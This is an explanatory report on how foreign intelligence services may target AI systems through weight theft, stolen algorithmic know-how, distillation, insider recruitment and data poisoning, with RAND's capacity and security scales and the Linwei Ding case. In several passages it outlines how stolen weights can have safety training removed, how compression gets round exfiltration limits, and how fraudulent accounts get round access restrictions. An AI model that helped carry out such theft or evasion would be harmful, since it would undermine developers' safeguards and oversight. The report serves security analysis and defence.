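# What foreign intelligence services seek from AI systems: theft, espionage, sabotage and influence

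## What do intelligence services want from AI systems, and what can they target?

An intelligence service is a state body that gathers secrets abroad and carries out covert operations. Such services have long sought valuable technology. In artificial intelligence (AI), their targets can include models that are expensive to train, the know-how behind them, the companies that build them, and users' conversations with them. A service may want to steal a model, learn its developer's plans, read what users type, make the system fail, or influence the decisions people make with its help. A defence that works against one of these may be useless against another.

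Counterintelligence is the work of detecting, stopping, misleading or exploiting foreign intelligence services, and the case for treating AI as part of it predates the current generation of chatbots. Jim Baker (2018), a former general counsel of the FBI, called the protection of AI "a classic counterintelligence problem in a novel and high-stakes context" in *Artificial Intelligence*, an essay for the national-security site Lawfare. He thought the subject was badly neglected and wanted officials to draw up a "heat map" of the AI ecosystem, showing which assets need protection, how vulnerable each one is and what gaps remain. He also warned that defenders can never be sure whether they or their adversaries have the better idea of which assets matter.

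### What an intelligence service does

Baker's essay distinguishes espionage, covert action and counterintelligence. Espionage means collecting secret information by secret means, and it works best for the spy when the victim never learns that anything was taken. Covert action means trying to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad while hiding the government's role, and it includes sabotage and secret disinformation campaigns. Counterintelligence works against both. Besides arrests, it includes turning the other side's recruits into double agents, expelling diplomats, and warning companies that a hostile service has taken an interest in them.

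A criminal gang that breaks into an AI company usually wants money, and if it wants a ransom, it has to reveal itself. A rival company wants a better product and has to worry about courts and customers. An intelligence service works for a government, so it can keep secret access for years without making money from it, and its own state is unlikely to prosecute it. Its costs are also different. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, points out that analysts often judge an attack by what its tools would cost to buy or develop. One more attack costs far less than that for a state that has already built the tools and uses them repeatedly.

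In practice the categories overlap. US officials use the wider term "foreign intelligence entity". The *National Counterintelligence Strategy 2024* (2024), from ODNI, the office that oversees the American intelligence agencies, applies it to state services, terrorists, criminal organisations and foreign corporations. Brian Drake, a former Defense Intelligence Agency analyst, wrote in War on the Rocks' *Protecting American Investments in AI* that Russia is known for working between crime and official acts, through surrogates it can disown if they are caught.

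The most prominent case that blurs the line between commercial copying and state espionage involves Chinese companies. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), published by the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of large-scale distillation, which means training their own models on the outputs of American ones. It says the companies did this "likely with Chinese government awareness". But a government can know what its companies are doing without having ordered it, paid for it or received the results, so awareness alone does not make commercial copying an intelligence operation. PC Gamer reported that China's embassy had rejected an earlier White House version of the charge as "pure slander".

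### The parts of an AI system

Baker divided an AI system into hardware, software, data, and input and output devices, then added talented people and a lot of money, which counterintelligence officers might forget. A slightly finer division helps for today's large models.

One target is the model itself, a very large file of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model performs well, and anyone who steals them can run the model without paying to train it. RAND cited training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, two leading models of 2023. The thief still needs computing power to run the model, which RAND estimated at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). He also needs the architecture, the arrangement of calculations that uses the weights, but he may be able to infer it from the file.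 With his own copy, he escapes the developer's monitoring and restrictions. The file's size is the main thing in the defender's favor. The weights of a frontier model, meaning one at or near the most capable of its time, run to terabytes, and copying terabytes is easier to notice than copying a page.

Training data is a less obvious target for theft. Developers scrape much of it from public sources or buy it from commercial suppliers, as RAND noted, so a competent service could collect much of it without stealing it. A service may gain more from altering the data than from having it. Data poisoning means planting material in training data to change what a model learns, and Drake argued that engineers may not notice until the model starts producing significant anomalies, or may never notice.

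Code is the set of programs that prepare the data, train the model and run it for customers. The code draws on algorithmic insight, which another RAND study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), defines as the novel techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. This insight is found in code and documents, in messages between colleagues, and in people's heads. It is also very valuable. The study cites an estimate that between 2012 and 2023 better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months.

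A stolen insight can help a spy's side train better models, whereas stolen weights give it a model to run. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique that uses people's judgements of a model's answers to improve it. A spy who had obtained it before publication could have helped his side improve every language model it trained afterwards, provided it had the chips, data and engineers to train one. Andrew Grotto, a former White House cyber official, said in Axios' *Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle* (2024) that someone who steals a chip maker's secrets still has to build the hardware, whereas someone who steals AI code can use it quickly. This is true of a thief who already owns a data centre, but a thief without one may have to sell what he took.

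Chips and data centres matter to an intelligence service mainly because they hold model weights and customers' data, and run training that someone could interrupt. A service could also tamper with hardware before delivery, but this is demanding. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted thought it much harder for weak attackers than tampering with software, because it takes physical access, relationships with manufacturers or a sustained presence.

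Staff hold passwords and know things that nobody has written down. In 2023 a senior FBI official told reporters that talent was "one of the most desirable aspects in the AI supply chain" for foreign adversaries, according to The Record's *FBI warns of adversaries using AI in influence campaigns, cyberattacks*. Participants in the workshop behind the 2026 RAND study ranked human intelligence, which means getting secrets out of people, as the top threat. They worried about bribes, extortion and employees who talk too much at conferences.

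The last target is the deployed product, meaning the app, the website, or the interface through which other companies' software sends requests to the model. It is the only part that developers build for strangers to use, so distillation doesn't require a break-in. The product also takes in what users tell it. ODNI lists health records, finances, location and political leanings among the personal data that adversaries want, partly because a hostile service can use such data to single out and blackmail individuals, and people tell chatbots about all of these. A service has a reason to care about what the product tells its users too, because people tend to believe machines. Drake cites research on a "technology effect", which is people's excessive optimism about answers that come from technology.

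*A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities* (Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues, 2026) identifies 31 classes of vulnerability across the parts of generative AI systems, from training data to the interfaces that users see. Most of them differ fundamentally from traditional software flaws, so a developer who fixed every conventional bug would still have to deal with most of them.

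### Aims, targets and methods

Talk of "AI espionage" tends to merge what a service wants, what it goes after and how it gets there. It is better to keep these apart. The aim is the result that the service is after, the target is the part of the system (or the person) that it attacks, and the method is the means of attack. There are five aims:

- Theft: taking the model, or the know-how for building one.
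- Insight: learning about the developer, including what it can do and what it plans. (Algorithmic insight, despite the name, is something to steal and so belongs under theft.)
- Collection from users: obtaining what people and organisations reveal when they use the system.
- Sabotage: making the system, or the developer's work on the next one, fail or perform badly.
- Influence: shaping what people believe or decide by way of what the system tells them.

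Sabotage and influence can look alike, since both may involve tampering with a model. But a sabotaged model does its job badly, while one used for influence may do its job very well apart from a slant on the few subjects the service cares about.

Recruiting an engineer can serve all five aims. Mondaq's *FBI Warns Of Evolving Tactics In Trade Secret Theft And Economic Espionage* summarises a video in which Roman Rozhavsky, who heads the FBI's counterintelligence division, describes the current technique. A plausible online consultancy, often fronted by a persona made with AI, commissions something innocuous such as a research paper, then escalates its requests towards company secrets. An engineer with broad access at a frontier developer who went along with this could copy the training code (theft), report when the next model is due and how it did in testing (insight), or pull the conversation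 logs of a particular ministry (collection from users). She could also corrupt the training data so that the model fails at certain tasks (sabotage) or favours one government's account of a territorial dispute (influence).

The example is hypothetical, and a careful developer would not give one engineer all of that access. But it shows that investigators who uncover a recruitment know the method, and perhaps the target, but may know very little about the aim. If they assume theft and look only for copied files, they will miss any altered training data.

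A service can also pursue a single aim in many ways. RAND counted 38 methods that could help an attacker reach a model's weights, including stolen passwords, bribery and an armed break-in. Drake adds venture capital investment, which can give a foreign state's surrogate a board seat and privileged information without a break-in.

All of this concerns attacks on AI systems, which are distinct from spying with the help of AI. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an example of the latter. Hackers used the company's Claude model as a tool against about 30 organisations, according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025).

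### How capable is the attacker?

A state operation can be anything from a junior officer with a phishing kit to a programme the size of a company. RAND's 2024 study therefore grades operations by operational capacity (OC) on a five-level scale, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also use.

| Level | People | Time | Budget for the operation | Typical source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
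| OC2 | One capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Professional hackers looking for an opening |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Many foreign intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | Up to $1 billion | The top priorities of the most capable states |

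The scale grades operations, not actors. The strongest states can mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful at OC5. Capability depends on staff as well as money. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* describes the staff of such an organisation as a mix of hackers, saboteurs, surveillance and logistics specialists, and human intelligence agents, who can work on one target in several ways for years.

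RAND's OC3 category includes both a ten-person hacking crew and a lone employee with a grievance because defending against either takes a similar investment. An engineer recruited by a foreign service fits neither description well. She has an insider's access with a state's money and planning behind her, so she looks more like part of an OC4 or OC5 operation.

RAND judged that attackers below OC4 likely could not use eight of its 38 attack routes, so a company that prepares only for criminals will leave some routes undefended. The experts RAND consulted agreed much more about what weak attackers can do than about what OC4 and OC5 attackers can do, so the scale is least certain in the range where intelligence services operate. A parallel scale of security levels, SL1 to SL5, grades the defences meant to stop each class of attacker.

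### Grades of evidence

Claims about espionage against AI rest on very different kinds of evidence, the firmest of which is a conviction. In early 2026, according to Mondaq, the US Justice Department won its first conviction for stealing confidential AI technology to benefit a foreign adversary. In 2023, the FBI official quoted by The Record had said that the bureau had not brought any AI-related cases to court.

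A charge ranks below that, because an indictment contains what prosecutors believe they can prove and a court has yet to decide the case. Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, had been charged but not convicted in March 2024, when Axios reported his indictment on charges of stealing AI secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies.

An official allegation, such as the distillation advisory of September 2026, is weaker still, because no court tests it and the government making it may keep its evidence secret. When a company blames a state, as Anthropic did in its 2025 report, the claim lacks even a government's backing, though the company may well have seen more of the evidence than anyone else.

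If researchers corrupt a test model's training data and the model's answers change, they have shown that the attack can work under their conditions, but not that any intelligence service has tried it. When officials allege that somebody has carried out an operation, they often give few details of how. Laboratory results and official allegations therefore can't substitute for each other.

The claims with the weakest support are those that someone has only argued. A good example, from Drake's essay, is that a patient service might leave a rival's AI system alone until its users trust it completely, and then attack. This is plausible and fits what services do elsewhere. ODNI says that foreign intelligence entities are already preparing for potential attacks on American energy, communications and transport networks. But Drake cites no case of a service using this strategy against an AI system.

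Secrecy complicates all of these grades. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. If they are right, court records and press reports overrepresent clumsy operations, and the lack of a known case is poor evidence that nothing has happened. But outsiders cannot check what those experts know, and an argument from undetected attacks could support almost any estimate of the threat.

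## What would a state gain by stealing a model's weights?

A state that stole a frontier model's weights would save a lot of money. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on AI risks, puts the cost of developing a leading closed model (one whose weights the developer keeps private) at hundreds of millions of dollars. A rich state could pay that without spying, but it can't easily use money to speed up development, so the value of stolen weights depends mostly on how much time they save.

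### What comes with the file

A state that stole a commercial model's weights could use the model without its safeguards. The developer's filters and monitoring software run on its own servers, so a stolen copy doesn't include them. The model's training to refuse dangerous requests is stored in the weights, but whoever holds the weights can remove it with further training. People already do this to open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a malicious user can retrain such a model for harmful purposes or undo its safety training. An intelligence service could do the same to a more capable stolen model, then use it for hacking without refusals and without the legal, commercial and reputational concerns that restrain the developer.

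A stolen copy also helps a state attack the original model. Developers monitor people who probe a commercial model through its public interface, and may close their accounts. An intelligence service with the weights can run as many trials as it likes in private. The same review notes that malicious actors may be able to use open-weight models to find vulnerabilities in similar closed ones. A stolen copy should work better, because it is the same model. A service could look for inputs that make the model malfunction, then use them against the ministries and companies that rely on it. This is an inference from work on open models, and no public case shows a service doing it.

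The developer can't take the file back, either. It can fix flaws in the model on its own servers but not in the stolen copy, and it can't tell how many further copies exist.

### Unreleased models

The best models to steal may be ones that AI companies haven't released. These internal models include future products still in testing and specialised models that the companies use for AI research. A state that stole a research model could use it to build its own next model. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, a 2025 opinion piece, argues that theft of internal models is the real risk to American interests. It adds that Chinese hackers who target these models could end up knowing more about American capabilities than American leaders do.

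Outsiders can't query an unreleased model, so they can't copy it by distillation, and a state that wants it has to steal it. Stealing it before release also gives the thief a longer lead over rivals. If rivals need four months to match a model once it is on sale, a service that steals it three months before release is ahead of them for seven months.

However, an unreleased model may be unfinished, and it should be easier to protect. RAND distinguishes five environments in which a developer has to guard weights: training, research, internal use, the public interface, and the premises of customers who run the model themselves. An unreleased model should be in only the first three. RAND also points out that commercial models are hard to isolate because they have to stay online for customers. A developer can restrict access to an unreleased model much more tightly, if it is willing to inconvenience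 its own researchers.

### Chips and engineers

Running a stolen model for secret work is cheap. At the running cost RAND estimated in 2024, an intelligence service could process a billion tokens a day for less than $5,000. Even if today's largest models cost ten times as much to run, the bill would be less than $50,000 a day, which a state could easily afford.

A government that wanted to use the model across its whole economy would need data centres on roughly the same scale as the developer's, and such capacity is scarce even for legitimate buyers. *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the newsletter of the research organisation Epoch AI, reported in June that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply. The Cipher Brief suggests that Chinese developers could use a stolen model to train smaller, cheaper ones, and so sidestep American export controls on chips. These models would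 cost less to run, but training them would still require chips, and they would probably be less capable than the original.

The thief also needs engineers who can make an unfamiliar model run well. Much of what a model does depends on the software around it, often called a harness, which lets it run commands and edit files. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI, points out that developers train models in harnesses such as Anthropic's Claude Code, and that tests with a simpler set-up don't fully show what the models can do. A thief with only the weights would have to rebuild the harness or accept worse results. A large state has people who could do this, but the model would be becoming outdated while they worked.

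### How long stolen weights keep their value

A stolen model will still write code as well as it did when it was taken, but its advantage over models the state could download for free will shrink as open models improve. How far open models lag behind closed ones is therefore a rough measure of how long stolen weights are worth having.

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open model had lagged the best model of any kind by an average of four months since January. It compared models on an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. For each day, it took the best open model and measured the time since the last date when the best model of any kind was no better, allowing for statistical error. The lag grew to six months when the open model had to have a strictly higher score.

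Open models are a fair guide to what a state could get without stealing, because any government can download them. Some of China's strongest models are open. In Epoch's data, Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 151.6. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus, which users can reach only through an interface, scored 149.1, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 158.2.

Four months is probably too low an estimate of the gap between open and closed models. Epoch gives two reasons: open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, and the leading closed developers don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would make it nearly eight months.

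An intelligence service may care more about hacking than about general ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of the organisation's findings, put open models six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities as of October 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a lag of four to seven months in its own tests that summer, down from six to ten for earlier open models. Both compared the latest models from the Chinese company Z.ai with American ones. CAISI, the US government's counterpart to AISI, did not express the lag in months in its overall verdict on one of these models, GLM-5.2, but judged it "still significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models" in cyber.

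Together, these estimates suggest that a newly released model keeps its lead for four to eight months, and that stealing one would therefore erase less than a year of advantage. Some warnings about theft describe a larger loss. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, says that adversaries who steal weights "could erase potentially years of technological advantage". The warning makes more sense for an internal model far ahead of anything public, or for a future in which the developers of open models stop publishing their best work.

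A short lead also affects how a service should steal models. On RAND's scale, a standard operation by a capable intelligence agency takes about a year. A model that was the best in the world when the operation began would have a free equivalent well before the operation ended. A sensible planner would therefore seek a foothold (hidden access kept for later use) where the developer stores its models, and copy each new one as it appeared. So an intruder who has taken nothing yet may be a bigger problem for the developer than one who got away with last year's model.

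Some of the gains would outlast the stolen model's four-month lead over free models. In that time, the state could use the model to break into many networks, and it would still have access to them after free models caught up. Any flaws it found in the model by studying its copy would stay useful as long as customers kept using the original.

### Routes to the weights, and levels of defence

RAND's 2024 report is the origin of the framework that this field now uses for such theft. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. For each of the 38 attack routes on their list, they looked for real attacks in which somebody had used it, and concluded that attackers had already used the vast majority. The list has nine categories:

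- running unauthorised code on the developer's machines
- stealing or guessing passwords and other credentials
- breaking the system that controls access
- going around the main defences, for instance to a less secure copy
- attacks specific to AI, including distillation
- eavesdropping, or reaching networks with no outside connection
- physical entry, up to an armed break-in or a military takeover
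- attacks through suppliers
- human intelligence, such as bribery, extortion or placing a candidate in a job.

RAND stresses that strong security against one category of attack does not protect against the others. A company with excellent software security can still hire someone who steals the weights. Some physical methods are also inexpensive. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that can give full remote control of a device. The experts agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk, and that nobody knew much about how feasible the AI-specific attacks were.

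To score each route from 1 to 5, RAND asked how likely a single operation was to succeed with it against an average technology company. The researchers then drew up minimum measures for each of the five security levels:

| Level | Should probably stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, reputable cloud providers, access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for an easy target | Weights kept on servers only, outside security reviews |
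| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Very few people with access, and software that lets them use the weights but makes copying hard |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Protection beyond SL4 |

RAND offers these as benchmarks for security teams to adapt, not as a complete standard or a compliance regime. The step from SL2 to SL3 matters a lot here because SL2 doesn't account for insiders at all, so a company at that level has little protection against an engineer whom a foreign service has recruited.

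More recently, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that security varies across the industry, though it does not assign levels to named companies. Some developers have committed to protecting weights against crime syndicates and insiders (roughly SL3), while others have made no public commitment. The report cites research indicating that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers. Developers could make some improvements quickly, but securing hardware supply chains and buildings would probably take years. Companies also lack governments' classified intelligence about threats.

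Outsiders can't easily check whether a company has kept its commitment. Even if every developer that made this one has kept it, the best of them have prepared for criminals and disgruntled staff, while states fall mostly in the two levels above.

### Getting the file out

An intruder who reaches the weights still has to copy them out. A model with one trillion parameters (the individual numbers in the file), stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. Copying it takes about 28 hours at 10 megabytes a second, or about 12 days at 1 megabyte a second. Some models are larger. Kimi K3, an open model that Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the investor Tomasz Tunguz.

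| Speed of copying | 1 trillion parameters | 2.8 trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 10 megabytes a second | 28 hours | 3 days |
| 1 megabyte a second | 12 days | 32 days |
| 0.1 megabytes a second | 116 days | 324 days |

The table assumes one byte per parameter. Developers also store models at two bytes, which doubles every figure.

This is why SL4 includes hardware limits on the rate at which data can leave. These limits work even against an intruder who has beaten every other defence, provided he can't tamper with the hardware. They can also be low without disrupting a text service, because text takes up little data. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) assumes that an average user generates ten pages of text a day. That is about 30 kilobytes, so a million users need only about a third of a megabyte a second. Images, audio and especially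 video need far more, so a developer that sells them has to set a higher limit.

A slower theft gives the defender more chances to notice. If the defender has a 2 per cent chance of spotting the intruder each day, a thief who needs 12 days escapes detection 78 per cent of the time, and one who needs 116 days about 10 per cent of the time. The 2 per cent is illustrative, as nobody has published a good estimate of the real figure. Delay also makes the stolen weights less valuable. At a tenth of a megabyte a second, copying the one-trillion-parameter model takes nearly four months, by which time an equally good open model may be available.

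Brown and colleagues found that a thief can get around this defence by compressing the weights before sending them, accepting some damage, and repairing the model afterwards at far less cost than training it from scratch. They concluded that compression could cut the transfer from months to days. Their main experiments used small open models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, so the result for frontier models is an extrapolation. Still, a developer that sets its limit by the full size of the file is probably overestimating its protection. Limits on network traffic also don't stop an insider from carrying the weights out on a storage device, which is one reason SL4 bans devices near the machines that hold the weights.

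### Has any state done it?

RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which the weights of one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cited press reports from 2023 and 2024 about models from Meta and the French company Mistral, and attributed neither leak to a state. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented case of weight theft as of December 2025, though it noted other breaches at leading AI companies, including an intrusion into Microsoft's email systems.

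The most prominent accusations since then have been about things other than weights. The American agencies' charge of September 2026 concerns distillation (Rozen and Vicens, 2026, *US accuses Chinese AI firms of 'malicious' copying of AI technology*). Linwei Ding, the former Google engineer, remains convicted of stealing trade secrets, which according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* concerned the hardware and software of Google's data centres for training AI. The judge has overturned his conviction for economic espionage.

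Perhaps no state has stolen a frontier model. An intelligence service might well decide against it, since the weights are awkward to move and become outdated within months, while open models are free. Engineers and their documents may be easier to get at, and information from them stays useful for longer.

Or perhaps a state has stolen a model's weights without outsiders knowing. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the victim may not notice. RAND notes that most intrusions by advanced attackers last for years before anyone discovers them, and a frontier model goes out of date much sooner. A company that discovered a theft would have commercial reasons to keep quiet, and a government might prefer to keep it secret and watch the thief.

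If a Chinese company had put stolen American weights into its products, its models might have suddenly moved much closer to the frontier. Epoch AI found instead that the average lag of open models grew slightly, from three months in the period up to October 2025 to four in 2026. This is weak evidence against open commercial use of stolen weights, because a company that took a few months to retrain and disguise a stolen model would show much the same lag. It is almost no evidence against secret use, because an intelligence service that used its copy only for hacking would not appear in the benchmarks at all.

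Developers could improve the evidence by adding forensic watermarks to their weights, hidden marks that help an owner recognise a copy. Brown and colleagues tested such watermarks and found that they required few resources and were reasonably robust. A developer that had marked its weights could examine a suspicious open model and perhaps prove where it came from. It would still need to obtain the suspect file, and an intelligence service has little reason to publish one.

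## Why take know-how or outputs instead of the weights?

A state that steals a model's weights gets only that model, and within months it could download an equally good one for free. If it wants to build good models of its own year after year, it may do better to take its rivals' algorithmic insight. Or it could open accounts with the developer, ask the model many questions and train another model on the answers.

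| | Weights | Algorithmic insight | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the taker gets | One complete model | Better or cheaper models of his own | Training material for a partial copy |
| How long it helps | Four to eight months, until free models catch up | Until rivals find or publish the same thing | Until the developer's next release reopens the gap |
| How he takes it | A break-in or an insider, and terabytes to move | Files, conversations, or hiring the people who know | Through the public service, against its terms |
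| What he still needs | Chips to run it, and the software around it | Chips, data and engineers to train with | A decent model of his own to improve |

Algorithmic insight is probably worth most to a state that is short of chips. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that the halving of computing needs every eight months amounts to a roughly threefold increase in effective computing power each year. At that rate, a developer that learned everything its rival had discovered in the past year could train as if it had three times as many chips. The real gain would be smaller, because no thief would get everything and the developer would have found some of it anyway. But American export controls make it hard for China to buy more of the best chips, and a technique that gets more out of the chips it has is a partial substitute.

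Know-how is also much easier to smuggle out than weights because it takes up less data. Prosecutors said that Linwei Ding, the former Google engineer, copied about 14,000 pages, which would come to 42 megabytes as plain text. With outbound data limited to 0.1 megabytes a second, a one-trillion-parameter model would take nearly four months to transfer, while Ding's pages would take seven minutes.

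### Why know-how is hard to guard

A developer can keep its weights on a few closely watched servers, but it can't guard what its staff know in the same way, because that can leak through a conversation or a screen someone else can see. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues listed 44 attack vectors for algorithmic insight, compared with the 38 for weights in RAND's earlier study.

The experts who ranked human intelligence as the top threat thought it highly feasible for attackers at every level of capability, from the lowest (OC1) to the highest (OC5). They said the same of exploiting weaknesses in a developer's own staff and procedures. Anyone can talk to an engineer, whereas stealing weights from a well-defended company may take a state's resources.

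The study sets out five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5), each matched to a class of attacker. The first two are ordinary good practice, much of which frontier developers may already follow. ISL3 adds formal data classification, a programme to detect insider threats, divided networks and supplier checks. At ISL4 and ISL5, a developer would need isolated buildings shielded against eavesdropping on electronic emissions, staff vetting to government standards, and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication. According to the study, developers might need a government's help with some of this.

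Every level above the first relies mainly on compartmentalisation, which means dividing information so that few people know all of it. This makes research less efficient, since a researcher who can't discuss a failed experiment with the team next door may repeat it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect security to conflict with productivity more for insights than for weights, because the restrictions have to cover people's daily work and not just a set of machines.

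They don't say which level a developer should reach. A company might reasonably defend its weights at the fourth level and its insights only at the second, if it thinks the weights are the more likely target. It can't protect only the insights, though, because someone with the weights can work out some of the techniques behind them.

### What Linwei Ding took

The Ding case is the best-documented theft of AI know-how, and it involved no hacking. Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on software for its supercomputing data centres. In spring 2022 he began copying text from internal documents into the notes app on his work laptop. He then turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal cloud account, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. The government counted 1,255 documents that he had moved this way by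 spring 2023.

The secrets concerned the hardware and software for training models, not any model's weights. The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* lists the design of Google's own AI chips, its systems built on graphics processors, a custom network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer.

Meanwhile Ding was looking for a second career in China. By about June 2022 he was discussing becoming chief technology officer of a young Chinese company, which Mint names as Rongshu. In 2023 he founded his own company, Zhisuan, and that November he pitched it in Beijing at a demonstration day run by MiraclePlus, an investment firm with a start-up incubator (The Wire China, 2026). A Zhisuan document from the same month mentioned experience with Google's platform and added that "we just need to replicate and upgrade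 it". Prosecutors said that Ding had not told Google about either company, and that while he was in China an intern had used his ID card to make it look as if he was at the office.

In late 2023 Ding also applied to a government-sponsored "talent plan" in Shanghai, one of the schemes Chinese authorities use to attract skilled people. In December he downloaded the files to his own computer, and he resigned less than two weeks later.

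Prosecutors charged him in March 2024 with four counts of theft of trade secrets. In February 2025 they replaced these with seven counts of theft of trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. His lawyers argued that the documents weren't legally trade secrets, and that nothing showed he had meant to use them for his company or for China. On January 29, 2026, the jury convicted him on all 14 counts after three hours of deliberation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026).

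On August 20 the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, overturned half of that verdict, acquitting Ding of economic espionage but leaving the theft convictions in place. On September 1 he sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and more than $189,000 in restitution. The standard range was zero to six months, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, and Chhabria went above it because he thought the range didn't reflect the seriousness of the theft.

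Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports that the Justice Department is appealing the acquittal, and MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing his conviction. On October 19 the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three related firms, saying that MiraclePlus had given Zhisuan seed capital. MiraclePlus denies having invested in Zhisuan, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*.

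### Did China's government direct him?

After the verdict, Roman Rozhavsky of the FBI said Ding had stolen the secrets "on behalf of China's government". Judge Chhabria later found that the evidence didn't support this. To convict someone of economic espionage, prosecutors must prove that he intended or knew that his theft would benefit a foreign government or a body it controls. Chhabria's doubts were largely about timing. The prosecution had put the theft between May 2022 and April 2023, but its evidence that Ding hoped to work with Chinese state bodies dated from the following autumn. Prosecutors replied that a reasonable jury could have concluded that he had planned to work with them from the start.

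Chhabria disagreed, and MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes his reasons. He saw no evidence that the people Ding worked with in China were tied to the state, or that Ding had meant to give secrets to an official. He thought the evidence suggested that by late 2023 Ding had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government". Someone with that intent could sell to the government without telling it where the technology came from.

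Even if the espionage convictions had stood, they wouldn't have shown that an intelligence service directed Ding. He had asked Judge Chhabria to dismiss the charge, arguing that no foreign government had sponsored or coordinated the theft. Chhabria refused because the law doesn't require that, Courthouse News reported. An engineer who steals files hoping to please a ministry could therefore be guilty of economic espionage without ever meeting an official.

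An acquittal doesn't prove that no service was in touch with Ding, either. But the published accounts of the trial mention no handler, instructions or payment from a service, and his behaviour doesn't look like that of a trained agent. A competent service probably wouldn't want its source to appear on stage in Beijing promoting a company built on his knowledge of Google while he still worked there. The most likely explanation is that Ding stole for himself and expected the Chinese state to be a good customer.

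A government that offers money and status to people who bring home advanced technology can benefit from thefts it never ordered. Those thefts are still a counterintelligence problem, and investigators who look only for a handler will miss them.

### How distillation works

Collecting a model's outputs doesn't require an insider. In distillation, a developer sends many prompts to a stronger model (the teacher), records the answers, and trains its own model (the student) to answer the same way. The student doesn't receive the teacher's weights or training data, and its developer doesn't learn how the teacher was made. Because the student learns from examples, it is best at the kinds of task the prompts covered and may be poor at others.

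DeepSeek showed how effective this can be when it distilled its own reasoning model, R1. Its January 2025 paper describes training smaller models on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1's help. One of these models, with 32 billion parameters, solved 72.6 per cent of the problems in a hard American school mathematics competition. When DeepSeek instead trained the same base model by trial and error, without R1's examples, it solved 47 per cent.

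The dispute is about companies that distil other people's models without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published on February 23, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is 20 times the number of examples DeepSeek had used to train its own student models. Anthropic said the companies had broken its terms of service and its restrictions on where people may use Claude. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions to harvest its models' outputs.

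In April the White House also accused China of industrial-scale distillation, and it has committed to sharing intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* reports that in July Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science and technology office, said Moonshot had tried to take proprietary functions from Anthropic's Fable model.

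The advisory that the NSA, CISA and FBI published on September 8 says that the six companies it accuses have extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns*, the advisory accuses DeepSeek of using American models' outputs to help train R1 and its earlier model V3, and Moonshot of using them to improve its Kimi models at software engineering and mathematics. It also accuses Z.AI of drawing on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to develop its models' step-by-step reasoning.

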